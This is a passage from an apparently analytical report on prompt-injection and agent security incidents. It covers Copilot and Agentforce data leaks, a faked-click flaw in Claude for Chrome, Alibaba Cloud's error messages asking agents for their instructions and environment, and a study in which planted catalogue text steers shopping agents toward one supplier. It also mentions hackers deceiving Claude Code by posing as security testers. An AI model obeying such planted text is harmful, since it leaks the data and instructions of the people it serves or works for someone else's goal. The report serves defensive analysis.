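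Microsoft's fixes didn't obviously get faster. It took about four months to fix EchoLeak fully. In 2026, it took four to seven weeks to fix the sandbox flaw, depending on when in Cato's reporting period Microsoft learned of it, and about three months or more to fix the Bing route. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

That seems fair as a judgement on prevention, but customers were better off than if they had needed to install the fixes themselves. The vendor applied every patch on its own servers, so it reached every customer at once, and a criminal who read about ReLeak in December could no longer use it.

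They can also limit which data the agent can read, which doesn't depend on the vendor. An agent that sorts new leads doesn't need access to existing customers' accounts. If Larkfield used Agentforce and restricted the agent to the leads table, a planted lead could expose other leads but not Hadley Water's discount. That restriction would have limited both ForcedLeak and SalesBleed. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) describes an April attack, between those two, in which the firm Capsule Security got data out of Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio through public forms. The restriction might have helped there too.

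### Claude for Chrome and the unchecked click

An attacker can also misuse an agent without planting any text. Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in the user's browser. In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security said another extension could start Claude's tasks by faking a click.

Browsers mark each click to show whether a person or a program made it. Claude for Chrome had nine preset tasks that a user could start by clicking on Anthropic's website, but it did not check the mark. A malicious extension with permission to run on that site could therefore fake a click and start any of the nine. According to IT-Branschen, the researchers noted that the attacker could choose only from these tasks and could not give Claude arbitrary instructions.

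According to TechRadar, Manifold reported the problem on 21 May, Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, and the faulty code was still unchanged eight updates later. Staff at The Hacker News (2026) unpacked version 1.0.80, dated 7 July, and found no check for fake clicks in any of its 90 code files. They also found that a setting in the address of the extension's side panel could switch off its permission checks. At that time they found no CVE for either fault and no advisory from Anthropic.

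The attack needs a malicious extension on the victim's computer, which is much harder to arrange than sending an email. But the defences built for prompt injection would not stop it. Anthropic wrote the preset tasks, so a text filter would find nothing hostile in them, and a model trained to follow its user would treat the task as the user's request. The log might also be wrong. If the extension recorded that Priya had clicked, an investigator would think she had started the task.

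Programmers have known for years how to check for fake clicks. Two other faults in the same extension, both from earlier in 2026, also concerned the source of commands. One let any website send prompts to Claude without the user noticing. The other, called ClaudeBleed, occurred because the extension trusted all code running on Anthropic's site without checking which program had sent a command.

### Incidents that were not prompt injection

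Researchers found all the attacks in the table and reported no victims. A count of real thefts therefore has to come from other sources, and some well-known incidents don't belong in it.

The OECD monitor's entry on Capsule Security, for example, covers flaws that researchers discovered and the vendors patched. It is labeled an incident on the grounds that somebody had exploited the flaws in practice, an explanation the entry attributes to an AI system. A researcher's demonstration extracts data from a test account, so a database that records it as harm will make attacks on companies look more common than they are.

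The Salesloft Drift theft of August 2025 reached more than 700 organisations through stolen Salesforce tokens. Drift is a chat agent that Salesloft sells for company websites, and many customers had connected it to Salesforce. The thief didn't have to deceive a model, and the tokens would have worked just as well if Drift had not used AI, but people often list the theft among AI incidents because Drift is an AI product. Antipov mentions a similar compromise in late 2025 of connections between Salesforce and the software company Gainsight.

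Break-ins that attackers carry out with their own agents are a separate problem. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. The hackers deceived the model by pretending to be security testers, but they controlled it from the start. A victim could have had no AI agents of its own. Such a company would need ordinary security measures, such as patching its servers, and defences against prompt injection would not have helped it.

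These distinctions affect what a company should spend money on. A better injection filter would have made no difference to the Salesloft Drift theft.

### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

At the start of December 2026, a developer in China reported a case closer to prompt injection in ordinary use, in which the text came from his own supplier, the large hosting company Alibaba Cloud. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how an AI agent had been running routine queries for him through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries began to return a long block of English text instead of the normal answer.

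The text was addressed to the agent and presented itself as a technical requirement. It asked for:

- the user's login name and the email address attached to their code
- the computer's public internet address and, where relevant, its cloud provider
- the agent's name and model
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, its instructions and limits, and the tools it could use

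None of this information was necessary for the queries. Taken together, the answers would let a stranger learn a good deal about how a company had set up its agent. If Larkfield's agent had complied, it would have sent the supplier its instructions to quote list prices and promise no delivery dates.

In a statement on 2 December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that its abuse controls had blocked an agent's requests and returned a prompt asking for details of the environment. It said the agent's frequent calls had triggered the controls. It also said it had wanted to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from normal use and would have used the answers only for security. It promised to act in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and to stop returning such messages as prompts.

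The developer's own checks are consistent with this. He repeated the requests with a separate program and confirmed that the replies came from Alibaba Cloud's real address. The replies appeared only when a request included the official tool's exact identifying text. Small changes to that text produced ordinary errors instead.

Alibaba Cloud has admitted trying to collect data by injection, but nobody has shown that any data leaked. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. The company hasn't said whether it received any. It blamed a high rate of requests for the prompt but hasn't explained why a single request was enough to bring it back, although the developer's earlier hour of heavy use may have flagged his account. Another user of the same forum couldn't reproduce the behaviour, and nobody outside the company knows how many customers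 it affected.

The case is still important because the text came through an official tool, from a supplier the customer was paying, in reply to the customer's own request. Companies planning for prompt injection usually worry about strangers' emails and web forms. An agent that labels data by source would probably have been set up to trust text from this supplier. A gateway might also have let the answer out if the reply address belonged to a supplier on the approved list.

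Cloud companies face automated abuse and have a legitimate need for fraud controls, but Alibaba Cloud could have used an error message to tell the customer that the account was sending too many requests and ask them to get in touch. A person would then have decided what to disclose. Because the questions went to the agent instead, the customer might never learn that anyone had asked.

### When a supplier wants a sale

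A supplier can turn a customer's agent to its own purposes without asking for data. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studied suppliers that plant instructions in their own product descriptions.

Suppose Hadley Water has an agent that compares pumps from three makers and has information about the utility's budget and past pump failures. One maker adds text to its catalogue instructing any agent that reads it to keep this pump at the centre of the comparison, explain how the pump meets the particular customer's needs, and offer to help with the next step. The maker knows nothing about Hadley Water, but the agent uses the information it already has to explain why the pump suits the utility.

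The researchers tested this on 144 invented decisions with GPT-5 as the assistant. Six language model set-ups, including GPT-5, played the customers. Every option met the customer's basic requirements, and the planted text changed no product facts. They ran the test in three existing systems for agents that make suggestions unprompted, and compared the full set of planted instructions with neutral text.

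| Agent system | Rise in customers choosing the supplier's product |
|---|---|
| PARE | 77.4 percentage points |
| TGL | 47.0 percentage points |
| ProPerSim | 33.7 percentage points |

These figures are averages over the six simulated customers, and the rise appeared with each customer in every system. Further tests showed that matching the product accurately to the customer's needs mattered more than giving a more detailed proposal. In longer conversations, the supplier's aim kept influencing how the agent answered objections, sometimes even when the customer finally refused.

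Simulated customers may be much easier to persuade than a purchasing manager, so the effect could be quite different in size with people. The assistant was also a 2025 model. The experiment does show that an agent can stay within its permissions and give true, relevant advice while working towards somebody else's goal.

None of the tools for catching leaks would detect this, because the agent makes no unusual request and the supplier receives no private data, whereas Alibaba Cloud's text included a request for it. Hadley Water would just buy a different pump. It could protect itself by showing the model only prices and specifications in fixed fields, but the model would then not receive useful points written in plain language, such as a warning about hard water.

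### Why so few thefts are confirmed

Researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers can use prompt injection to take data from widely used products, but there are very few confirmed cases of criminals using it to steal from a company. This may be because criminals seldom try it, or because their victims can't tell when they do.

The attack is probably rare. Salesloft Drift shows how much a thief can get with stolen tokens, which work every time and don't depend on what an employee asks. An injection like ReLeak has to get past a classifier, reach the model at the right moment and have a way to send the data out, which the vendor can block for everybody in one day. Thieves who steal data for extortion also have to tell the victim, so if injection had produced thefts on the scale of Salesloft Drift, investigators would probably have traced some of the ransom demands back to it.

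Cato, which found the ReLeak flaws, says it knows of no real attacks, but that is weak assurance because Cato can't search the records of Microsoft's customers and so couldn't have seen one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) accurately says that researchers know of no real attacks. Faisal's introduction attributes to Microsoft the stronger claim that no customers were affected, but his article supports only Cato's more cautious statement.

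A victim might not have noticed an attack. The EchoLeak email was written so that Copilot did not cite it, and Copilot's audit log had gaps until August 2025. SalesBleed could end with a notice that the data was safe, and in ReLeak the documents leaked from Microsoft's own servers after the employee had finished. A company that lost a customer list in any of these ways might conclude months later that a departing salesperson had taken it.

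The two explanations probably apply to different kinds of theft. Large thefts followed by extortion are hard to hide, so the lack of known cases involving injection is decent evidence that it hasn't yet become a common tool for them. Quiet thefts, such as a competitor taking one price list, would leave almost nothing for the victim to find, so the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that they aren't happening.

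Vendors and their customers could reduce the uncertainty by checking their own records. Microsoft can search its logs for image requests that Bing forwarded to unfamiliar servers with long strings of text in the address, then publish how far back it looked and what it found. Salesforce's customers can search their leads for instructions addressed to an agent. If several hundred companies did this and found none, that would be much better evidence that the attack is rare than any statement so far.
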